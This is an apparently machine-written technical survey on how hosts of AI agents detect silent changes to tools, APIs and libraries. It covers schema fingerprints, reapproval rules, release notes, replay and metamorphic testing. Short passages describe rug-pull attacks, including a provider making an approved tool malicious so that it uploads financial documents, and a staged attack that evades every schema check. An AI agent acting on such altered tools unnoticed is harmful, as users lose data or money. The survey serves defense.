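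- **Fingerprint.** The host calculates a hash of the definition, a short code that changes if anyone edits even one character. It stores the code when the user approves the tool and compares it with a new one later.
- **Structural comparison.** A program lists what the developers added, removed or altered in the schema, and works out whether the new schema still accepts every old call.
- **Test for new values.** A program works out whether the new schema accepts anything that the old one didn't.
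- **Changelog.** A person or a language model looks for the change in the release notes. In Desktop Commander's *DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, the developers advise users to pick the shell best suited to the task.

| Check | Result for version 0.1.35 |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The definition has changed |
| Structural comparison | New optional argument `shell`; all old calls are still valid |
| Test for new values | `shell` was always absent and can now be any text |
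| Changelog | Advice about choosing a shell |

An agent that learned the tool on version 0.1.34 needs to know whether a call with only a `command` still runs in the same shell. It can't tell from any of the four results, because when a call leaves out `shell`, the server can take the value from its own configuration, which the schema doesn't show.

A fingerprint also doesn't detect changes to text it doesn't cover. GitHub's developers described the new default for `private` in an argument's description, so a hash of only the tool's main description could have missed it. A hash of the whole tool list causes a false alarm whenever the server lists the same tools in a different order. Model Context Protocol (2026) now recommends a fixed order, mainly to help with caching, but a separate hash for each tool avoids the problem.

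### When an update gives an agent more power

Many hosts ask the user to approve a tool before an agent can call it. *SchemaCaps* proposes a rule for when an update to the tool should require a new approval. The rule is a precise version of the test for new values.

For each argument, the rule considers the value that takes effect in a call. This is the value the model wrote or, if the model left the argument out, the default declared in the schema. If there is no declared default, the rule records ⊥, which means that the server decides. Let V(*a*, S) be the set of values that argument *a* can have across all the calls that schema S accepts. The host can keep the old approval if the new schema S′ satisfies

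V(*a*, S′) ⊆ V(*a*, S)

for every argument *a*.

In Desktop Commander 0.1.34, `shell` could only be ⊥, because the tool rejected any call that included it. In 0.1.35, it can be ⊥ or any text. The old set of allowed values doesn't contain the new one, so the host suspends the tool and asks the user. Asking is reasonable here because the user may have restricted which commands the agent can run, and a restriction written for one shell may not work in another.

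Checking arguments one at a time can miss new combinations. Suppose a schema requires either `id` or `full_path`, and an update drops this requirement. A call could already omit either argument, but now it can omit both. To be safe, the host asks about any change to a schema that links its arguments in this way. The researchers also proved, with the proof checker Coq, that a series of updates can't gradually add new values if each update passes the test. The proof assumes that every comparison is correct.

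The meaning of an agent's calls can change without giving the agent more power. GitHub's change to `private` adds no new values under this definition, because omitting the argument used to mean ⊥ and now means `true`, which any call could already request. The definition therefore gives no reason to ask the user, even though the same call now has a different effect.

### How often each rule asks

The researchers applied several rules to 565 release pairs, formed from 604 releases of 39 MCP servers. They found 1,197 changed input schemas, counting each tool separately in each pair. Of these, 580 kept every old call valid, and 412 of the 580 widened what a call could contain. The most common reasons for the widening were a new argument in a schema that had rejected unlisted ones (167 changes), a wider range of accepted values (134), and a schema that began to accept unlisted arguments (129).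 Some changes had more than one reason.

The table shows how many times each rule would prompt the user to reapprove an existing tool. *Pinning* means prompting whenever the fingerprint changes.

| Rule | Official servers | Third-party servers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask if an old call might now be invalid | 24 | 593 | 617 |
| Ask if the schema might accept new values (*SchemaCaps*) | 40 | 605 | 645 |
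| Pin the input schema | 87 | 1,110 | 1,197 |
| Pin the schema and all descriptions | 109 | 1,895 | 2,004 |

Every rule would also ask about the 907 tools that the updates added.

The first two rules trigger questions at about the same rate, but for different updates. The compatibility rule never triggers a question when old calls remain valid, so it misses the updates most likely to contain a silent change. The SchemaCaps rule triggers a question for all 412 widenings, but not for at least 323 updates that make some old calls invalid, because those updates only remove options. An agent that makes one of those invalid calls will usually get an error.

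Pinning everything would catch every silent change that the developers wrote into the definition, but it would produce about 3.5 requests per release, and more than eight for the most downloaded third-party servers. In 807 cases, only a description or title had changed. Many of these edits probably just improved the wording, but some could matter, since providers often state the allowed values only in prose. The SchemaCaps rule ignores descriptions, so it would miss these edits.

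These counts measure interruptions to a person. A host could instead respond to a changed fingerprint by having the agent discard its old notes about the tool. This would interrupt nobody, but the agent would lose many notes that were still correct.

A more selective rule would limit requests to arguments that affect what the tool acts on, where data goes or how a command runs. The researchers used a program to identify these arguments by name, which would have reduced the 645 requests to 413. But when they labeled a sample by hand, they found that about a quarter of the flagged arguments were harmless and that the program had missed at least 40% of the important ones, including `saveScript`. After this review, they counted at least 76 updates that added or widened an important argument. They didn't ask users how many of the 645 requests would seem unnecessary.

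The researchers also tested the rule on 600 artificial schema changes with known answers. An earlier version had let 27 widenings through. After they fixed the two causes, the current version let none through, but it made unnecessary requests for 46% of the changes that didn't widen anything. That rate could be quite different in practice, because the artificial changes were not meant to match the mix in real updates.

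### What clients do now

In September 2026, the researchers examined eight clients and scanners. They ran four against a test server whose file-reading tool changed mid-session. The update removed a restriction on the tool and added a `webhookUrl` argument, but kept the name and description. For the other four, they read the source code or documentation.

| Product | Response when a schema widens |
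|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript and Python development kits | Use the new schema without comparing it with the old one |
| Vercel AI SDK | Same by default; an optional check reports any change |
| VS Code | Keeps the approval, which is tied to the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Fetches the new list; permission rules match tool names |
| mcp-scan | No warning, because it hashed only the description |
| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Not known |

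None of the six products whose behavior the researchers could determine asks for approval again. Three of the six are development kits, so an application built with one could add its own check. The mcp-scan developers have since removed the tool's fingerprint check.

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler's *ETDI* (2025) proposes a stricter system, in which providers sign each version of a definition and the client asks the user for approval again whenever the version or the definition changes. This defends against providers who gain approval for a harmless tool and then make it malicious. In one example, a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number but starts uploading financial documents. A signature on the definition would expose an edit to its text, but it remains valid if the provider changes only the code.

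### Repairing calls that don't fit the schema

A host can also compare each call with the current schema before sending it. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested a system that does this and then helps the model correct its mistakes:

1. A validator checks the tool's name, the required arguments and the structure of the call.
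2. If the call contains no tool name, the model chooses again from the available tools.
3. If the call is still invalid, the model gets the task, the current definition, its own call and a list of the errors, and has one chance to write a corrected call.

The researchers altered tool definitions without changing what the tools did. They renamed or reordered arguments, added misleading text such as examples with old argument names, and added unrelated tools with similar descriptions. On 300 tasks from a benchmark called DICE-BENCH, the system raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, from 71.7% to 81.3%. On 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, it raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5%. Retrying without the error messages improved accuracy by only one or two percentage points, so the messages account for most of the gain.

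Renaming did little harm, however. Altering only the schemas reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 76.0%, and repair then raised it to 83.0%. Since this is higher than the original score, most of the repairs must have fixed mistakes unrelated to the new names. Adding a single distracting tool reduced accuracy more, by 4.7 points.

The benefit also depends on the model. GPT-4o mini lost only 2.5 points when the definitions changed, and repair recovered 2 of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Llama 4 Scout often left out the tool's name, and the system recovered only 1 of the 11 tasks that the model had failed because of the changes.

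The models in this study had never used the old definitions, so they had no earlier calls to repeat. The agents that Xu and colleagues tested had used old definitions, and they often wrote a field's old name even when the current definition showed the new one. A validator could catch this mistake only if the new field were required or the schema rejected unlisted fields. An old call would also pass if only the meaning of a number had changed.

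Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that such undetected mistakes were rare in their tests. Of the 67 tasks that Qwen3.5-9B solved with the original definitions but failed with the altered ones, 65 involved a call that the validator could recognize as invalid or incomplete. But this share depends on which changes they chose to test. If a default changes and the schema still accepts the old call, the validator finds no error, so the repair step never starts.

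### What release notes leave out

Release notes are the only one of the four checks that can reveal a change in a tool's code when the definition has stayed the same. They help only if the developers noticed the change and wrote it down.

Modrzejewski, Rokita and Neumann (2026), in *How Python Audio Libraries Change Across Releases*, measured how often developers use release notes to record a change that is easy to find, the removal of a module (a file of code that other programs can import). They compared the files in successive releases of 49 packages and searched the notes for the name of each missing module. The name appeared in 8.9% of cases, but after checking a sample of the matches by hand, they estimated that only 4.3% of removals were actually mentioned. In version 0.0.11 of Coqui TTS, a speech library, the developers moved several modules, but none of the eight entries in the release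 notes mentions the move.

This probably overstates how much users were missing, because some of the modules may never have been meant for outside use, and the search didn't cover migration guides or warnings in the code. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite a study by Du and Ma that found a much lower omission rate. In 45 Python packages, the changelogs omitted 114 of 405 breaking changes, or 28%.

A removed module usually causes an error, so neither study measures how often developers record silent changes. The closest evidence is from npm, where Venturini and colleagues found some documentation, counting issue reports and pull requests as well as changelogs, for 78.1% of the changes that broke callers. Some of those changes were silent. Wu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Software Release Note Issues on GitHub*, examined 1,731 problem reports about release notes and found that writers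 more often leave information out than get it wrong, especially for breaking changes. Changelog entries are therefore good evidence of the changes they list, but weak evidence that nothing else changed.

Even complete release notes have to be matched to what the caller does. *DepRepair* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model for this. The system reduces the notes to a list of specific changes, finds the lines of the caller's code that each change affects, and chooses a repair strategy for that type of change. The model then writes a correction, and the caller's own tests check it. For an agent, the equivalent of that code would be its own notes and saved scripts. A model could also turn release notes into test inputs, but using them requires running the tool.

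### Notices from the provider

Under the July revision, Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) requires a client to open a connection and request notices of changes to the tool list. The server replies with the types of notice it agrees to send, and may leave out any it doesn't support. When a notice arrives, the client should treat its saved list as out of date and fetch a new one.

The notice doesn't describe the change, so a client can't tell what is different unless it has kept the old list. A client can also miss a change when a local server restarts with a new release. The server keeps no record of the earlier subscription, so the client has to subscribe again. It then gets notices of later changes, but not necessarily of the one that the restart introduced. Some clients also don't act on the notice. A user reports in *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*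 that Cursor's command-line program doesn't fetch the new list until the session restarts.

A client that receives no notice of a change relies on the time limit attached to its saved tool list. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls this limit a hint, since the server can change its tools before it expires. A client may fetch the list early if it has reason to suspect a change, such as an unexpected error about an unknown tool or invalid arguments, but a silent change produces no such error.

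Web API providers can include two standard warnings in the headers of any response. One of these, the `Deprecation` header, gives the date from which the provider discourages use of a function. *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field* (Dalal and Wilde, 2025) specifies that the header doesn't signal a change in what the function does. After that date, developers should no longer assume that the behavior will stay the same, but the header doesn't indicate when it changes.

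The `Sunset` header gives the date when a function is likely to stop responding. *The Sunset HTTP Header Field* (Wilde, 2019) does not specify how often the data behind the function will change before then. Few providers seem to use the header. API Evangelist's *Sunset* lists only six in its catalog that declare it in their specifications, though others may send it without declaring it.

Both headers are for functions that a provider wants callers to stop using. A provider that changes a default but expects callers to keep using the function has no reason to send either. An agent that reaches the web API through an MCP server may also not see the headers unless the server passes them on.

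### Changes behind unchanged text

These checks can't detect a hidden silent change because it doesn't alter anything they examine. In one staged test in *SchemaCaps*, a server changed what a tool did but kept its schema, and the attack succeeded under every rule, including the strictest form of pinning. For the same reason, Kim and Kang conclude that comparing definitions or fetching them again can't detect the changes they found in the Git and database servers.

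Pinning a package's version doesn't protect against changes in an outside service that the server relies on. *ProbeID* (2026) reports on a tool whose behavior drifted over repeated checks even though its version was pinned.

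## Detecting a change by running calls

None of the checks on Desktop Commander's definition could show whether a call with only a `command` still runs in the same shell after the update. A host could find out by sending the command `echo $0`, with no other arguments, to versions 0.1.34 and 0.1.35 and comparing the replies. On Linux and macOS, this command prints the name of the shell that runs it.

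*Differential testing* means running the same call on two versions, or at two times, and comparing the results. It doesn't depend on what the developers wrote down, so it can find hidden silent changes as well as visible ones. However, it covers only the calls somebody thinks to run.

### Saving, replaying and comparing

A host could test an agent's tools in six steps:

1. Save a set of calls, each with its arguments and its complete result.
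2. Repeat each call a few times before any update. Whatever differs between these runs is normal variation.
3. Remove or replace the fields that vary, such as request numbers, and sort lists that have no fixed order. Drop calls whose results still vary.
4. After an update, or at regular intervals, make the same calls again, starting from the same data.
5. Compare the new results with the saved ones. An error where there used to be a result is a loud break. If the call succeeds but the result differs, repeat it to make sure.
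6. If the difference persists, mark the agent's notes about the tool as out of date.

Removing fields that vary between runs can hide a change. If a tool returns the time at which it created a record, deleting that time would hide a switch to another time zone, which most of the developers in the microservice interviews did not regard as breaking. A safer option is to replace the field with a check, for example that the time is within a minute of the call. Random results need similar treatment. Two runs of lodash's `_.sample()` rarely return the same result, but a host that compared only the form of the result would still detect a change from a list of three items to a single item.

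Some variation will get past the baseline runs. If a call gives an unusual result 10% of the time, two baseline runs both look normal 81% of the time, and the host will then treat the call as stable. Each later replay has a 10% chance of a false alarm. Repeating a suspicious call reduces this to 1%, because both replays would have to be unusual. With 50 such calls, the chance of at least one false alarm is still

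1 − 0.99^50 = 39%.

Repeating a call can also hide a real change. While operators replace a server's copies one by one, some calls reach an old copy and others reach a new one, as in Kim and Kang's load-balancer test. A difference that appears in only some calls may therefore come from an update in progress.

### Old versions, old results and side effects

What the host can compare depends on whether the old version still runs and whether the call changes anything.

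| Situation | What the host compares | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions run | The results of the same call on each | An outside service that behaves differently between the two runs |
| Only saved results exist | Today's result and the saved one | Data that has changed in the meantime |
| The call has side effects | The requests sent, or the data stored, in a sandbox | A sandbox that doesn't behave like the real service |

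If the old version still runs after an update, the host can send both versions a call it never made before the update and compare the results. This is possible for local MCP servers whose old packages still install, and for web APIs whose providers keep several versions running.

Godefroid, Lehmann and Polishchuk (2019), in *Differential Regression Testing for REST APIs*, compared versions of Microsoft's Azure networking services. They used a program called RESTler to generate sequences of requests, since a later request often needs something that an earlier one created. They tested changes to the service and changes to its specification separately, because a mistake in either can break a caller. Before comparing responses, they had to allow for trivial differences, requests that finished in a different order, and random variation. Across 17 versions deployed from 2016 to 2019, they reported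 nine faults in the services and five in the specifications. The method can therefore find faults in a large commercial service, but the counts don't show what share of the faults it found.

If a host can compare new results only with saved ones, as with most remote servers, it has to choose its calls before the update. It should also pick calls whose answers ought to stay the same, such as the contents of a particular past commit or of a record in a test account. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the tool has changed or only the data behind it. Cummaudo and colleagues did this by submitting the same images to labeling services for 11 months.

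Calls with side effects must be run where they can do no harm. Replaying GitHub's `create_repository` would create a real repository each time. Kim and Kang avoided this by running both versions against a recorder and comparing the requests the server tried to send. With a remote tool, a host usually needs a test account instead, which it has to reset after each run.

The host should compare the stored data as well as the response. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the services gave the same response to an outdated call as to a correct one, so comparing only the responses would not have detected the change.

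### What existing tests catch

Software researchers have mostly studied differential testing on libraries. Chen, Bi and colleagues reviewed 43 methods for detecting breaking changes and found that they detect changes to signatures accurately but are limited in detecting changes to behavior. Most methods that run code need calls to run, and the easiest source is developers' existing tests.

One way to detect a change is to run a library's old tests on its new version. *Taming Behavioral Backward Incompatibilities via Cross-Project Testing and Analysis* (Chen, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) cites a study that did this for 68 pairs of successive versions of 15 popular Java libraries and found an average of more than 12 failures or errors per pair.

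Their own system, DeBBI, runs the tests of programs that use the library. A popular library has too many callers to test them all, so DeBBI searches for the most relevant ones, using the library's changed classes as the query. It ranks callers by how well the classes they use match that query. It ranks a caller lower if that caller resembles one already chosen, since the two would probably reveal the same change. Within each caller, it runs only the tests that can reach a changed class.

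For Java's standard library, this ranking reduced the time to find the first incompatibility by 99.1% compared with running callers' tests. Across several libraries, DeBBI found 97 bugs, 19 of which had been confirmed as previously unknown when the paper appeared. A host with thousands of saved calls could rank them the same way, starting with calls to the tools that changed and avoiding near-duplicates.

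Callers' tests still miss most faults. In *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2021) first measured how many of a program's calls to libraries its tests run. In 521 Java projects, the average was 55% for libraries the project uses directly and 26% when they also counted calls made through other libraries. In *FIKA*, Gamage, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) found an average of 54% in eight Java projects.

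Hejderup and Gousios planted 1,122,420 small faults, such as a changed comparison sign, in library functions that the tests of 262 projects did run. On average, the tests caught 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% in indirect ones. The tests ran all these functions, so a lack of coverage can't explain the misses. Multiplying the two averages for direct dependencies, 55% and 47%, suggests that tests would catch about a quarter of such faults across all of a program's library calls.

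The researchers also built Uppdatera, which, like Sembid, analyzes code without running it. It flags an update if the program can reach any code whose logic appears to have changed. It caught 74% of the planted faults in direct dependencies and 64% in indirect ones, but it raises more false alarms. Among 22 real updates, the researchers judged four to be unsafe. The projects' tests missed three of these, while Uppdatera caught all four but wrongly flagged seven of the 15 safe updates.

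Gamage and colleagues had a language model write short programs to run the 1,465 library calls that no test covered, and it succeeded for 609. These programs contain no assertions, but differential testing doesn't need them because the old version's result serves as the expected one.

### Recording calls at the boundary

*Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* presents Gilesi, a tool that uses a calling program's tests only as a source of inputs. While the tests run, Gilesi records every call from the program to the library, with its inputs and its result or exception. After the library is upgraded, Gilesi runs the tests again and compares the two records, even if every test passes.

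For example, in version 1.9 of commons-text, a Java library for handling text, the function `getTokenList` split "apple,banana" into a list that the program could edit. In version 1.10, it returned a list of fixed length instead. A test that checks for the two items passes on both versions, but a program that later tries to add a third fails on 1.10. Gilesi reports the change because its records for the two versions contain different types of list.

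The researchers tried Gilesi on two Java libraries and 27 programs that use them. They replaced the bodies of 158 library functions, one at a time, with a line that returned a default value, such as zero. The programs' tests detected 141 of the changes (89%), and Gilesi detected those and ten more (96%). The seven it missed either affected only side effects, such as written output, or made no difference because the function already returned the default value.

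Erasing a function is a much bigger change than most updates make, which probably explains why the tests did so much better here than against Hejderup and Gousios's small faults. The researchers expect Gilesi to have a larger advantage on subtle changes, but they haven't tested this.

To record a program's calls, Gilesi has to modify the program as it loads. An agent's host can record tool calls more simply, because every call already passes through it as a structured message.

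Records of this kind can also help explain a failure. *Who Broke Me?* describes BBCFixer, which starts from a test that fails after an upgrade:

1. It runs the test on the old and new versions of the library and records each call with its arguments and return value.
2. It lists the calls whose return values differ. Calls from the program's own code rank first, especially those from files named in the error message, and earlier calls rank above later ones.
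3. It searches the differences between the two library versions for lines that mention the top-ranked function or the error.
4. It gives these lines to a coding agent, which repairs the program.

In one example, a function called `format_date` returns "2026-08-11" on the old version and "11/08/2026" on the new one. A later function, `render`, also returns something different, but only because it received the changed date. BBCFixer picks `format_date` because it comes first. This narrows the search, which matters because the median upgrade in the benchmark changed 115,866 lines.

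With two low-cost models, BBCFixer raised the average rate of successful repairs by up to 17% and reduced the steps per success by up to 27%, compared with an agent that received no information about the upgrade. It needs a failing test, so it finds the cause of a problem that somebody has already noticed. A host could use the same approach after a failed task by replaying the agent's calls in order until a result differs from the original.

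### How many calls it takes

Replay finds a change only if at least one of the calls triggers it. If a change affects a share *q* of inputs, the chance that *n* random calls include an affected one is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Share of inputs affected | Chance with 20 calls | Chance with 60 calls | Calls needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 5 |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | 59 |
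| 1% | 18% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 2,995 |

When the share is small, the number in the last column is about 3/*q*. The calls have to be independent, so 60 nearly identical calls from an agent's log don't count as 60. The formula also assumes that the host detects the difference whenever a call triggers it.

By the same calculation, a change could still affect about 5% of inputs even if 60 random calls show no difference. An agent that made 1,000 similar calls could then get changed results on about 50 of them. Drawing the test calls from the agent's own history makes the estimate more relevant, because *q* is then the share of that agent's calls that the change affects.

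### Why chosen inputs beat random ones

GitHub's new default affects only calls that leave out `private`. If an agent leaves it out 5% of the time, 20 random calls from its history have a 36% chance of missing the change. A single call that deliberately leaves out `private` will always detect the change. For a tool with ten optional arguments, a host could check all the defaults with ten calls, each leaving out a different argument, although it could miss a default that applies only in combination with another setting.

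Random values are even less useful when an argument has to be a valid path, name or identifier. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Will Dependency Conflicts Affect My Program's Semantics?*, found this with Java programs that accidentally include two versions of one library. Java loads only one of the versions, which may not be the one the developers expected. An existing tool could generate tests to run on both versions, but it filled in the arguments at random. In one case, a program needed a path such as `/endpoint`, but the tool supplied `a*#`, and the test crashed before reaching the changed library function.

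The researchers then examined tests that had exposed 75 real differences between library versions. To call the changed function, a test often had to build an object first, and 98.5% of the constructors (the functions that build objects) needed at least one argument. Of these, 97.8% needed a specific value that a random generator would hardly ever produce. But for 56.9% of the constructors, the values they needed were already in the program's source code.

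The paper's tool, SENSOR, therefore takes its arguments from the source code. On open-source projects, it found 76.0% of the known differences, and 80.3% of its reports were correct. It also found 150 problems in 29 projects, and developers confirmed 81.8% of the ones reported to them. An agent could similarly take arguments from its own history, which contains paths and identifiers that have worked before.

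Language models can also write the tests. In *BreakGuard* (2026), Raj, Baudry and Costa gave a model each part of a Java program that calls a library and asked it to write tests. They used 89 real upgrades that had broken a program's existing tests, and counted a detection if a generated test passed before the upgrade and failed after it. The best setup detected 27 of the 89 (30.3%), for about $0.90 per detection.

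Most of the 27 were crashes, and the tests largely missed changes in results. The models, which included GPT-4o, are old, and newer ones may write better tests. But a generated test detects a changed result only if the model wrote an assertion about it. Saving the old version's complete result, as Gilesi does, avoids this problem.

### Inputs written from the release note

An agent can use release notes to find test inputs it has never used. For example, Python 3.12 made `sum()` more accurate. Adding ten copies of 0.1 gives 0.9999999999999999 on version 3.11 and 1.0 on version 3.12, but adding 0.5 and 0.25 gives 0.75 on any version. Someone who has read about the change can detect it with one call, while ordinary sums may never show it.

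In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured how much such inputs help when repairing a program after an update. Of the study's 73 tasks, 66 came from 60 documented changes to Python, Node.js and SQLite, and the other seven were controls that no change affected. Each task included the old program, the list of code fragments for a repair, a statement of what the program must do, and one or more typical inputs.

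For 52 of the affected tasks, the researchers ran every possible repair on the real software and used hidden inputs to decide which repairs were wrong. They measured how many of these would pass a check that used only certain visible inputs. They got the expected output for each added input by running the old program on the old version.

| Inputs used in the check | Wrong repairs that passed | Tasks in which the unrepaired program failed the check |
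|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs only | 41.0% | 34 of 52 |
| Plus one that the researchers wrote from the release note | 6.5% | 52 of 52 |
| Plus one from GPT-5.6-luna | 13.0% | 49 of 52 |
| Plus up to three from GPT-5.6-luna | 7.0% | 50 of 52 |
| Plus up to three, but only those GPT-5.6-luna considered still valid | 15.7% | 42 of 52 |

In every row, the check blocked only 1% of correct repairs. GPT-5.6-luna wrote its inputs without seeing the program or the hidden inputs. In the last row, the researchers dropped any input for which the model marked the old output as no longer required. This made the check worse because the model tended to rule out the inputs that revealed the change.

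The last column comes closest to measuring whether replay detects a change at all. Typical inputs exposed the problem in 65% of tasks, and three inputs from GPT-5.6-luna exposed it in 96%. The researchers' own input has a perfect score because they required it to expose the change. The 65% is probably too high for silent changes alone, since about half the tasks involved changes that cause errors. Typical inputs missed 57.1% of bad repairs after silent changes, compared with 29.7% after changes that cause errors. The input from the release note reduced the 57.1% to 8.0%.

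The 41% also depends on which wrong repairs were on the list. With a longer list that contained more obvious mistakes, typical inputs let through 27.8% of the wrong repairs, and the input from the release note reduced this to 4.5%.

The researchers then added wrong repairs that gave the right output on the typical inputs, to make the mistakes harder to catch. Of 297 such programs, 31 passed the check with the researchers' input and 24 passed with GPT-5.6-luna's inputs, but only 10 passed both. Some of the programs that got through used a limit that was slightly off. Catching such a mistake requires values just below and just above the limit, since one very large number can't reveal it.

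Weaker models wrote less useful inputs. On this harder list, inputs from Qwen3-8B let through 18.2% of all wrong repairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6-luna. Inputs from qwen3.6-35b-a3b let through 9.4% but also blocked 8.3% of correct repairs, partly because two inputs tested a 50-millisecond deadline with delays of 49 and 51 milliseconds and didn't give the same result every time.

### Programs that models wrote themselves

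Choosing from a list is easier to study than ordinary programming, so Chen, Zhu and colleagues also had three models write complete programs. Each model attempted each of the 52 tasks four times. The table covers wrong programs that ran without an error on the typical input.

| Model | Wrong programs | Passed with typical inputs | Passed with the release-note input added |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
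| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

The extra input was much less effective at catching GPT-5.6-luna's mistakes. A stronger model may handle the case described in the release note correctly and go wrong somewhere less obvious. But GPT-5.6-luna's 23 wrong programs involved only nine documented changes, so the percentages are imprecise. The model also made few mistakes, and the extra input reduced the share of all its attempts that were wrong but passed the check from 8.2% to 5.8%.

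The models also predicted the outputs for test inputs they had written themselves. These predictions were often wrong, and using them as a check would have rejected 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs, 49% of qwen3.6-35b-a3b's and 13% of GPT-5.6-luna's. It is therefore better to have a model choose the inputs and to get the expected outputs by running the old version.

The researchers wrote the tasks, the release-note inputs and the hidden inputs, which may have made their inputs look more effective than they would be elsewhere. GPT-5.6-luna's inputs partly address this concern. Three of the 176 happened to match hidden inputs, and without them the share of wrong repairs that passed was 9.0% instead of 7.0%.

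The study didn't cover web APIs or agent tools. Its method also works only if the old version is still running after the release note appears. By then, a user of someone else's remote server usually has access only to the new version and has no saved result from the old one for the input the release note suggests.

### Relations that must hold between calls

When a host has no old result to compare against, it can still check whether new results are consistent with one another. Software testers call this *metamorphic testing*. For example, adding a filter to a search should never increase the number of results. If it does, something is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct number.

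Each relation catches only certain faults. When the people-search service in SilentProbe apparently ignored a badly formatted company size, it returned the same number of results as it did without the filter, so the relation still held. A stricter relation would have caught the problem. If two filters divide the data between them, such as companies with up to 200 employees and companies with more, their results should add up to the total, but a service that ignores both filters returns twice the total.

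| Relation | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Adding a filter never increases the number of results | A filter that the service misinterprets |
| Filters that divide the data add up to the total | A filter that the service ignores |
| Leaving out an argument has the same effect as writing its documented default | A default that differs from the definition |
| A record read back after a write contains what the call requested | A renamed field that the service ignores |
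| An event created for a weekday appears on a date that falls on that day | A change in how the tool numbers weekdays |

Checking the relation about defaults would have caught the dangerous mismatch in GitHub's server, because on a copy still running version 1.3.0, leaving out `private` has a different effect from setting it to `true`. Checking the last three relations may require writing data, and therefore a sandbox or test account.

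On a live service, the data can change between two calls, so comparisons of counts need a small margin. A broken relation doesn't prove that the tool has changed, since the fault may have been there from the start. A tool can also change without breaking any relation. For example, if a weather tool switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the warmer of two cities would still have the higher number.

A program can also learn rules from past results. *AGORA* (2023) describes a tool that searches recorded requests and responses from a web API for 105 types of pattern that hold throughout the recordings. It can then use these rules to check responses to new requests. On 11 operations from seven commercial APIs, 81.2% of the rules it proposed were correct, and they caught about six in ten errors that researchers planted in the responses. The tool also found 11 real bugs in services including GitHub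 and YouTube.

Such rules depend on what the records happen to contain. If a weather tool had always returned Celsius temperatures between −10 and 40, a rule based on that range would flag a reading of 72.5 after a switch to Fahrenheit. The rule would miss the switch on a day when the temperature was −5°C, because the tool would return 23, which is within the range.

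## Choosing checks for an agent and testing that they work

Fingerprints, release notes and replay each miss some silent changes, and using all three on every tool would take many calls and raise many alerts. An agent's operator therefore has to decide which tools get which checks. The procedure below combines methods that researchers have mostly tested one at a time, and nobody seems to have tested the whole combination.

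### From a list of tools to a set of checks

1. List every tool the agent can call, and note where its knowledge of each one comes from: training, stored documentation, its own notes or the current definition.
2. Sort the tools by how much harm a wrong call could do and by whether a test call is safe. Calls that only read data are usually safe. Calls that write data need a sandbox, a test account or a dry run, in which the service shows what it would do without doing it.
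3. Assign checks to each group. Every tool can have a fingerprint, because that doesn't require running it. Replay suits tools that are safe to call, and read-back suits writes that the agent can reverse. An irreversible write needs a check before the call.
4. Set how often each check runs, based on how many wrong calls the agent could make in between.
5. Decide in advance what an alert triggers. The agent might reread the definition or discard its notes, or the host might suspend the tool until a person has looked at it.

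The table applies these steps to three tools that an office assistant might have.

| | Search for people | Create a calendar event | Send a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge (assumed) | Current definition and notes | Current definition and notes | Current definition only |
| Result of a wrong call | A wrong answer | A wrong event, which the agent can correct | Lost money |
| Safe test calls | Yes | In a test calendar | In a sandbox or dry run |
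| Checks | Fingerprint, replay | Fingerprint, read-back, replay | Fingerprint, test payment, approval by a person |
| Frequency | Fingerprint every session, replay daily | Read-back after every write, replay weekly | Fingerprint and approval before every payment, test payment daily |
| Response to an alert | Discard notes, repeat recent searches | Correct the event, discard notes | Suspend the tool |

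Read-back is the most useful check for the calendar, but how well it works depends on what the reading tool returns. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the reading tools returned plain words such as "Tuesday" and "Highest", so a mistake was easy to see. If a calendar stores day 0 and returns day 0, the agent can't tell that 0 now means Sunday instead of Monday.

The calendar's replay test should also change and cancel an event after creating it. In one *ProbeID* experiment, an altered storage tool saved new entries correctly but ignored attempts to overwrite existing ones, so a test that wrote only once would have passed. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a simulated calendar in which, according to its definition, a cancelled event should no longer appear, but both listing tools still return it.

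For the payment, read-back comes too late to prevent the first loss. Human approval helps only if the call looks wrong. If the tool began to read amounts in dollars instead of cents, a call for 5,000 would look the same as before but send $5,000 instead of $50. A test payment could reveal this, provided the sandbox runs the same version as the live service. *ProbeID* recommends reaching no verdict on a tool that has side effects but no sandbox or dry run. For a payment tool without a verdict, the cautious response is to leave it switched off or have a person make the payment.

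### How often to check

If a change is equally likely to happen at any time, it goes unnoticed for half the interval between checks on average, even if the next check is certain to catch it. Suppose an agent makes 40 searches a day and a change affects 10% of them. On average, the agent gets about 14 wrong results before a weekly check catches the change, compared with about two if the checks are daily.

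An operator who saves effort by rechecking mainly the tools that have changed before could miss most later changes. Bharti tested this approach on server descriptions in the MCP registry. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have covered about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions later changed, and about 10% of all servers whose descriptions did. Few servers had any earlier change to rank them by, and about half of the later changes were on servers too new to have a history.

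Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its fingerprint changes and regularly reviewing the whole list. The study didn't cover tool behavior, but regular reviews matter even more there, because a change in behavior that doesn't appear in the description leaves the fingerprint the same.

The more calls a check needs, the less often an operator can run it. *ProbeID*'s most thorough setting used about 500 calls per tool, which would be about 100,000 calls for 200 tools. A lighter version used 416 calls for 59 tools, or about seven each.

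### Habits that reduce exposure

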